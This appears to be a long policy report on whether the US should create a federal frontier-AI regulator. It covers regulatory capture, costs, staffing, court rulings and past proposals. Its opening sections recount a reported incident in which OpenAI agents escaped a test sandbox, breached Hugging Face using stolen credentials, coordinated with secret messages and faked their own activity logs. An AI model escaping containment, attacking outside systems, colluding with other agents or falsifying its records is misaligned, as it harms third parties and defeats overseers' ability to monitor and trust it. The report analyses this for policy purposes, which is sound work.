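The July 2026 incident gives both sides a more concrete case to argue about. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure how well they could hack. It ran them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages.

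The agents found an unknown flaw in that service. From there they moved through the company's research systems to a computer connected to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI believes they reasoned that Hugging Face might store the test answers. Staff had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

According to a later outside investigation reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours.

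The behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI discovered its own role when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this from a talk the company gave at a security conference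 in August. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies, rather than any public body, found the attack and traced its source.

The first announcement attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says the main cause was an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis.

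OpenAI had asked for that analysis and limited its scope. The investigators could look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when the warnings began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident.

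### How the objections look after the breach

The breach harmed another company and did not require a malicious user, so anyone who had called loss of control purely hypothetical was wrong. Thierer's demand for a concrete, near-term threat now seems satisfied, at least for cyberattacks that begin inside a laboratory. But there are no reports of injuries, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. The incident also provides little evidence about whether a model could help cause a pandemic, so Guha and colleagues' doubts about biological weapons remain.

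It also changes the argument about testing. A regulator could have found problems at OpenAI without a general measure of model safety, by asking whether a hacking test with the filters off had any route to the internet, and what staff had done about the behaviour they saw in May. Safety inspectors in other industries ask this kind of question. An inspector might still have approved the sandbox, since nobody knew about the crucial flaw, but the May warnings were easier to catch.

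Experience with state law supports the lock-in argument. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

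Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. They were unsure about the deception because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The faked logs have since made deception more likely. The lawyers thought catastrophic risk was the hardest part to prove, and it remains unresolved. KQED reads the California law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply because the company designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception.

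On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told California legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law had been in force for only seven months, and legislators had fixed a definition too early, as critics of early rules warn. But this is also an argument for an agency, since one with rulemaking power could have corrected the definition without a new statute. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

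### Which powers would have mattered

Requiring a licence to release models would have made no difference, because the main model was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. Requiring a licence to train models might have helped, but only if it set conditions on how the company tested the model afterwards.

A reporting duty could have helped if it had covered the events of May. If a law had given OpenAI 15 days to report any unexpected attempt by a model to leave its test environment, officials might have heard about the behaviour in early June, a month before the attack. This assumes that employees would have recognised what they were seeing, which is doubtful given the signs the company missed. A report filed in late July under the existing state laws would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed publicly, since those laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary.

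The lawyers Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report information that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or exposes a security failure, even if no one was harmed. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if it causes no damage. Arnold and Llerena warn against making the duty depend on the phrase "loss of control" alone, since companies could dispute its meaning.

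Officials also need to see models that the public cannot use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must already send the state periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But developers make these assessments themselves, and one that worries about the result may prefer a shallow assessment. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for the assessments, with regular reports that don't depend on a launch date. They add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing the results. A national security warning could then stay in a state office that lacks the staff and authority to act on it.

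A new agency could have set a standard for containing dangerous tests through rulemaking. That standard would have mattered before the breach only if the agency had foreseen that a software-fetching service might be the weak point, or had required enough monitoring to catch agents that got past it.

After the breach, the power to investigate would have been the most useful. The public still lacks an independent account of what OpenAI knew in May and who decided to continue. Members of Congress demanded key records, with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, so existing institutions may yet get some answers. State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed California bill, would have covered the incident. He is not a neutral judge, but the bill's annual outside audits might have examined the questions that OpenAI placed off limits.

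Nothing on this list requires a new agency. The Commerce Department could receive the reports, write the containment rules and demand the records if Congress gave it the authority and enough staff.

### What would a regulator cost?

CAISI's budget is small. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan puts it at $15 million a year, while Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have raised the budget to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

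A narrower House bill, which the Science Committee approved in the same month, would authorise $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

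Spending on similar bodies abroad suggests that $100 million is not extravagant. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year in 2025, without any power to bind developers. Testing accounts for most of a technical regulator's expenses, and legal powers would add to them. The European Union's AI Office has more than 125 staff and has powers over general-purpose models, but it also handles research policy and support for industry. Its budget is hard to compare with that of a separate agency because it is part of the European Commission.

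The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is far larger, spending a little under $1 billion a year and employing about 2,800 people. It recovers most of the money from the companies it regulates, by billing applicants for the hours its staff spend on reviews and charging licence holders annual fees. It oversees more than 90 power reactors, as well as fuel plants and many industrial and medical users of radioactive material, whereas a frontier AI regulator might have fewer than ten companies to watch. The AI regulator would need expensive staff and computers, but not a large network of inspectors unless it also licensed data centres, as ControlAI proposes.

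If each technical employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $15 million would pay for roughly 37 people and leave nothing for computing. With $100 million, an agency could spend half on computing and outside contracts and still employ roughly 125 people. That would be enough to test several developers' models at once, though probably not to examine every update.

### Hiring the staff

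Funding a new agency would not be enough to staff it. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, the government's standard pay scale, which stops just below $200,000 a year. AI laboratories can offer experienced researchers several times as much, including shares. Government scientists may also have less computing power, which matters to people who want to do research.

Guha and colleagues regard the shortage as one of the main practical barriers to any AI regulation. They cite a Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI that listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time staff. They also worry that a new agency would recruit its experts from existing ones. If the FDA lost its best AI reviewers to a frontier regulator, medical devices might become less safe. They count at least eight agencies with powers over AI, and oppose what they call an "AI superregulator"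 partly for this reason. The regulator they oppose would oversee more than frontier models, but even a frontier-only agency would compete for the same people.

Congress can relax the pay rules. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The Science Committee's bill capped how many such experts the centre could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap along with the one on funding. Higher pay would narrow the gap with the laboratories but not close it. Some specialists accept lower pay to work on public safety, as the British institute's staff have done, so an agency may not need to match private offers.

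The other solution is to let private organisations do the technical work. Trahan's office calls them "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* likewise praises the bill for drawing on the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department sets the criteria for licensing them. Private verifiers can pay market salaries, and the developers bear the cost. But the government must still know enough to recognise bad work. Guha and colleagues describe AI auditing as a young industry without established standards or a body of certified auditors, and suggest a public board to oversee it. Such a board would also need experts, though fewer.

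### Who would pay, and how much?

Congress could fund a regulator with a levy on developers instead of taxes. If five developers split a $100 million levy equally, each would pay $20 million. Anthropic stated an annual revenue rate of $47 billion in May 2026, so its share would be about 0.04 percent of its revenue. If the regulator cost $1 billion a year, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, Anthropic's share would be about 0.4 percent.

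If the same $100 million levy were split equally, a smaller developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 4 percent of that revenue, a hundred times Anthropic's rate. The cost of running a regulator is a weak objection for the largest companies, and Congress could reduce the burden on smaller ones by charging in proportion to revenue or computing power.

The levy doesn't cover the costs of compliance and delay, which could be far larger. Developers would have to keep records, prepare applications, pay auditors and answer questions from officials. Good estimates for frontier models are scarce. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build, or about 4 percent, and that outside verification could add up to €7,500. Those figures are for applications such as hiring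 software, and they can't simply be scaled up to a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because some of the work, such as writing a safety plan, doesn't grow in proportion to the cost of training.

Delay is probably a bigger drawback than expense. Guha and colleagues cite the FDA's review times as a warning. The median for new drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, though researchers suggested this was partly because the agency accepted weaker evidence. A frontier model might be out of date after ten months. Developers would also have to wait for the agency to be set up before they could apply. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes Guha and colleagues' work, estimates that establishing a licensing agency and its standards would take "months, if not years".

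If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost the company about $390 million at the May rate, nearly twenty times its share of the levy. The loss would be smaller because some customers would just buy later, but customers would also go without the model in the meantime. The present system causes delays too. At the same rate, Anthropic earned about $2.3 billion every 18 days, and some of that depended on the two models that went offline in June.

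How costly a new regulator would be depends heavily on the powers Congress gives it. Reporting requirements don't hold up a release, and Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden, such as a brief first notice with the details to follow once the company has contained the problem. A release licence would delay every covered model, including the safe ones, though short deadlines for officials would limit the delay.

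Whether a regulator is worth its cost depends on the size and likelihood of the disasters it might prevent. A body that costs $100 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. If compliance and delay bring the total to $5 billion a year, it has to cut the chance by five percentage points, and few people would claim that a new agency with imperfect tests could do that. A risk that nobody has yet measured well can therefore justify a cheap regulator, but an expensive one needs better evidence about the risk and about its own ability to reduce it.

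## Could the agency stay independent of industry and the president?

Even a well-funded regulator could come to serve the companies it oversees, or a president could use it to reward friends and punish critics. Advocates of a separate agency usually hope independence will prevent both. History gives some support for separating a regulator from the industry, but a June 2026 Supreme Court decision has made it much harder to keep one independent of the president.

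### How capture happens

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest because an industry influenced the officials responsible. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a regulator to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

An industry can capture its regulator without bribery if the regulator relies on it for expertise. Suppose a new agency wants to write a standard for isolating dangerous tests. Its staff have never run such tests, so they ask the few companies that have. The companies choose what to show them, and the industry's existing practice becomes the first draft. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most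 of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The agency could look for advice elsewhere, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says that technology companies restrict the data outsiders need and don't have to share their internal research. University experts may also not be fully independent. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

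Licence terms can then favour the companies that helped to write them. If developers must be able to withdraw a model within an hour, a company that runs its model on its own computers can comply, but one that publishes its model's weights can't. Requirements for a large security team or a record of every user would put small companies at a similar disadvantage. Such terms may also make the public safer, so it is hard to tell from the text of a rule whether a company has captured the regulator.

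Industry can also influence a regulator through its officials' careers. Officials who expect to work for a developer later have a reason not to offend it, and those who came from one may share its assumptions. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry, who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would benefit the company.

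Officials may favor developers they hope to work for later, so Congress could bar them from taking such jobs for, say, two years after they leave the agency. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them would refuse a government job on those terms. The agency could also borrow staff from companies. A policy brief by von Knebel for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, notes that such secondments can build expertise but raise the same worry about career incentives.

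### The evidence in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, none with people then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss, as an important channel of influence, and those in 13 named lobbying and similar advocacy. But most did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

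Most of the experts worried more that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that strict rules would keep out competitors, which is what critics of licensing usually fear. Only three discussed effects on competition. One argued that developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That is out of date now that Anthropic's revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. Another pointed out that a regulatory barrier hardly matters to a newcomer who already has to pay for a billion-dollar training run. This is still a good point about building a frontier model from scratch, but it doesn't apply to a small company that wants to adapt someone else's.

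Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) they want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing law. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Journalists tend to write about influence when it looks improper, so a count based on news articles can't show how often companies change a policy.

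The best evidence against industry capture comes from public comments. Federal agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and a company could in theory send officials more technical material than anyone else has time to check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture an agency by controlling its information.

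Their result eases the worry that companies flood officials with information, but not the worry that they withhold it, because a company that keeps its test results secret would also cite little evidence in a public comment. The study could not cover private meetings, either. Information overload came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while companies' control of what officials learn, usually by withholding information, came up in nine. An agency with the power to demand records would depend less on what companies volunteer, so weak legal powers are a cause of capture as well as a result of it.

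Groups other than AI companies would also lobby the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens could use a central regulator to protect themselves. This is a strong objection to an agency that oversees every use of AI, but an agency limited to catastrophic risk could do much less to shield a profession from competition.

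### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to encourage private nuclear power, protect the public from its hazards and continue making nuclear weapons. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". A strict safety rule could slow the growth of nuclear power, which the same commissioners had a duty to encourage.

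During the 1960s, according to another NRC account, a growing number of critics called the commission's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. On 11 October that year, President Ford signed the law that split the commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety the following January, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

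This history is an argument against putting a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote American business. The department's testing centre, CAISI, already has a duty to resist foreign rules that burden American technology. Congress could give a safety office inside the department its own director and budget, but the same secretary would still be responsible for both the industry's growth and its safety.

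Separating promotion from regulation removes only the conflict within an agency's own mandate. The NRC still has to learn about reactors from the companies that run them, and it collects most of its budget from those companies. Members of Congress and presidents who want faster growth can also press a regulator that has no duty to promote the industry. Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, when both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them.

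### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Under a programme that Congress required, some of a manufacturer's employees check its designs for the agency, according to Good Morning America. The arrangement gives the FAA engineers it would struggle to hire, but Boeing paid the engineers who checked its designs.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the first 737 MAX, which had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight"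 by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

Two of the failures are particularly relevant to AI. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing kept this result from its customers and the FAA, and that no rule required the company to share it. An AI law could fairly easily close the same gap by requiring developers to hand over unfavourable test results, including those from models they never release.

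According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", and some Boeing employees working for the FAA did not tell it about possible safety problems. A disclosure rule would not have fixed the FAA's management, and more legal power would not have helped, because the agency could already refuse a certificate. Congress could require managers to record why they overruled an expert and send the record to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. That would make pressure easier to discover, though managers could still give in to it.

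Independent verification organisations, the private auditors in several AI bills, would be less tied to the company they check than Boeing's employees were. But if a developer can choose its auditor and pay it directly, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the contract. An industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokers' body, would have a similar conflict of interest when writing rules. The government could weaken the auditors' incentive to overlook faults by assigning them to developers, paying them from a common fund and receiving their reports before the developers do. It would also need enough engineers of its own to recheck some of the auditors' work.

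### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independent commissions

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators from the president by limiting his power to fire them. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed a president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not for a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was more like a legislature's or court's than the executive branch's.

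In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him.

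The Court named three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court. A frontier AI regulator would need at least one of these powers, and probably all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of any commission with such powers from being fired without cause.

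Congress can still create a commission with several members, staggered terms and Senate confirmation. ControlAI's proposed agency has all three, but a president who disliked its decisions could now fire its commissioners. He could also dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. According to the ABA Journal, the 2025 dismissals were part of a wider campaign to install loyalists in place of independent agency leaders perceived as liberal.

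The Court left some exceptions open, saying that not every public body exercises executive power and citing an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an institute from being fired by the president if the institute only tests models and reports to Congress. The president could still fire the leaders of a regulator with the power to stop a model.

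The Federal Reserve is a special case. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept its governors' protection from removal, though *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling about the governor's chance to argue her case. The Court links the Federal Reserve to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator would have no such history.

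Roberts argued that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame. He also thought that protecting an agency from the president mostly makes it more obedient to Congress. These points are reasonable for ordinary policy, but voters can only blame a president for a decision they hear about, and AI companies may be reluctant to publicly criticize an official who will judge their next model.

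If Congress copied the old FTC model, a court would probably strike down the commissioners' protection from removal but leave the agency in place, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. The president would then control powers that Congress had meant for an independent body. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take powers back. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the original law that certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

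The Congressional Research Service says the decision also raises questions about lower-ranking officers and even the job security of civil servants. If a president could dismiss an agency's model testers for an unwelcome result, the testers would be much less useful as a check on the agency's leaders.

### Who decides what the statute means?

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges may still consider the agency's opinion but don't have to follow it.

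Suppose a law requires a licence for any "frontier model", and the agency decides that this includes a cheap modification of a published model. Under the old rule, a company that sued would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better. The agency would have a stronger case if the law covered "any model that the agency finds, by rule, to pose a serious risk of mass casualties", because Congress would then have explicitly left the decision to the agency. Judges would still check that the agency had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly.

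*Loper Bright* limits an agency's power to interpret law more than its power to find facts. Courts still generally defer to an agency's factual findings, such as a conclusion, based on its tests, that a model can hack into banks. Accounting Today notes that the Court has also restricted agencies' use of in-house judges, so a regulator might have to go to court to collect large fines. Together with *Slaughter*, these decisions give the president more control over policy and judges more control over what the law means.

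Courts that read an agency's statute narrowly can block abuses of power as well as useful regulation. A president who controls an AI agency can order it to stretch its statute against a company he dislikes, but judges no longer have to accept the agency's interpretation just because it is plausible.

### Could a president punish a disfavoured company?

A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power to damage the company that owns it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, raises this objection although it supports frontier regulation. Without public rules, it says, an administration could give the president's own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition. The administration could also delay one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

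The think tank points to the administration's relations with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight since February 2026 to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and in June the Commerce Department separately restricted the company's models. The think tank concedes that the June restrictions may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. But the government had published neither a standard nor its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the restrictions were a security decision or a reprisal.

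A new statute would give such a president another weapon, as opponents of a regulator can fairly argue, but the June episode shows that a president can already stop a model without a new statute. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever authority it uses. It also suggests that Congress should perhaps be able to override the restriction. An override would be slow, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a simple vote. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

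### What the safeguards cost in speed

Fixed terms no longer prevent a president from firing commissioners, but they still require him to remove someone openly instead of waiting for an excuse, and the Senate has to approve each replacement. They barely slow the agency until seats fall vacant. If a five-member commission needs three members to act, three vacancies would stop it. It could not then approve safe models under a licensing law or block dangerous ones under ordinary rules.

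The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require more than a simple majority vote. On a five-member commission split three to two between the parties, an order that needed four votes would need at least one from the minority party. The Service's report warns that such requirements can slow an agency or prevent it from acting. They would suit permanent regulations better than emergencies.

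Once fees are in place, they don't delay a regulator's work, but they don't stop the president from firing its leaders. They also make the regulator depend on industry, more so when only a few companies pay. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, the agency would lose a fifth of its income. A levy fixed by Congress would be safer than a fee for each application, which might encourage an agency to attract applicants by being lenient.

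Court approval has become more valuable since *Slaughter* because federal judges serve for life and a president can't fire them. Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide on emergency suspensions. But agents like those that attacked Hugging Face can do a great deal within a few hours, so even a one-day wait for a hearing could be too long. Congress could let an emergency order take effect immediately and expire after, say, three days unless a judge confirmed it. The government could then act with almost no delay, and an unjustified order would hold a company up for three days instead of months. A judge could still rule first on ordinary decisions about releases planned weeks ahead.

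Publishing the reasons for its decisions would take the agency a few days of writing in most cases. Companies could then compare their treatment with that of their competitors, and Congress could see whether officials had followed their own experts. The agency would sometimes need to delay publishing a full explanation of why a model is dangerous, because attackers could learn from it which flaws to exploit. It could immediately give the complete reasons to the company and a judge, publish a shorter version, and publish the rest after engineers had fixed the flaws.

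If the agency's order stays in force during an appeal, the appeal doesn't slow the agency, but it can be nearly useless to a company whose model is obsolete by the time it wins. If the order is suspended, the public bears the risk until the court rules. A short deadline for the ruling would help both sides, although technical evidence is hard to judge quickly. Appeals also favour companies with large legal budgets, and an agency that expects a long fight with the richest developers may choose easier targets.

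Court approval, published reasons and appeals mainly restrain a regulator that acts too aggressively. A captured agency is more likely to do nothing, and the company that benefits will not appeal. Congress could therefore require the agency to answer serious safety warnings within a fixed time and let a court enforce the deadline. If the agency missed it, a court could order an answer within months. That might be soon enough to correct a weak testing standard, but it would rarely stop a particular release.

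## What became of the federal proposals made before 2026?

Congress has never created a federal AI regulator, so nobody has tested such safeguards on one. Scholars, senators and campaigners proposed several between 2014 and 2025. The official record usually shows when a proposal lapsed but seldom why, so most explanations are partly guesswork.

### A robotics commission that would only advise

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings paper by University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo, proposed a small federal body for robots and AI. Calo began with complaints from Toyota drivers a few years earlier that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly. The federal car-safety agency couldn't work out whether software was to blame, so the government turned to NASA engineers, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought officials could not keep borrowing experts like this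 as more machines came to depend on complex software.

Calo's commission would have been separate from the existing departments. A handful of engineers, lawyers and policy experts would have funded research and advised other agencies, legislators and courts. Calo thought it would be a mistake to give the commission enforcement powers so early. He conceded that NIST or the White House science office could do some of this work, but he expected scattering expertise across several agencies to make less sense as robots spread.

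*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a reply in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, doubted that an advisory body would stay advisory. Calo had half admitted that it might not, since he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate the technology later. Congress did not take up his plan. CAISI now does some of what he described, though from inside a department, and several members of Congress want to give it binding powers. The magazine's prediction was therefore reasonable, whether or not an advisory body gaining power in this way is bad.

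### Altman's licensing agency

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licences. Second, he proposed safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he proposed requiring independent audits.

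Altman did not specify where in government the agency should sit. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he had proposed either an American agency or a global one. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover, Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he would rather define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

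The idea had support from both parties. The law firm Pillsbury named Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a federal AI agency at the hearing. Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who also testified, suggested a cabinet-level organisation. He wanted somebody to review a system before a hundred million people used it, and an agency that could recall it afterwards.

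The third witness, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, opposed creating a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies, and worried that designing a new agency would delay action on present harms such as election misinformation. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing bodies lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Under questioning from Booker, she also accepted that a specialised agency might eventually be necessary, so her disagreement with Altman was partly about timing.

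Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had a more basic objection, that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred a federal law that would let anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, such as on misinformation produced on a huge scale. Hawley thought the threat of a very large claim would change companies' behaviour long before a verdict.

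The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was open to an agency but, after a career spent mostly in law enforcement, doubted that creating one would be enough. He warned that Congress could set up ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Hirono pointed out that some remedies under discussion, such as labelling AI-generated images, did not need a licensing scheme. Durbin noted that an American agency would have no authority over foreign systems.

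Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it could slow American companies while China advanced, and impose costs that OpenAI could afford but a smaller company could not. Marcus added that rules might achieve little except to keep small competitors out.

Altman's critics have often suspected him of wanting regulation to protect OpenAI from competition. His testimony is some evidence against the simplest version of that charge, because he asked for regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and for lighter treatment of start-ups and open-source developers. But his proposal could still have protected OpenAI, whatever his motives, because a threshold that exempts small companies still applies to a challenger once it builds a model good enough to compete. By then the leaders would already have their licences and the staff to renew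 them.

Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign of sweeping AI legislation in Congress. Altman had offered senators an outline, but no one had yet turned it into a bill.

### Regulators for digital platforms

Two bills introduced that year would have covered some AI companies along with many other businesses. Welch told the hearing that he and Senator Michael Bennet had proposed a digital commission in 2022 and would do so again. They reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act in the Senate later that week. It would have created an independent five-member commission that could investigate online platforms, write rules for them and impose fines. The new version also covered services whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which would probably have included chatbots.

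In July, Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which also provided for an independent commission. The commission would have licensed the largest platforms and could have revoked a licence after repeated serious misconduct. This was close to what Graham had suggested at the hearing, except that the licence requirement depended on a company's size rather than on what its models could do. It would have covered a very large social network with no frontier model but might have missed a small laboratory with a dangerous unreleased one.

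Neither commission would have been a dedicated frontier regulator. Their staff would have spent much of their time on privacy, competition and harm to children, and Congress would have had to give them separate experts and powers to test advanced models. Both bills lapsed without a committee vote when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

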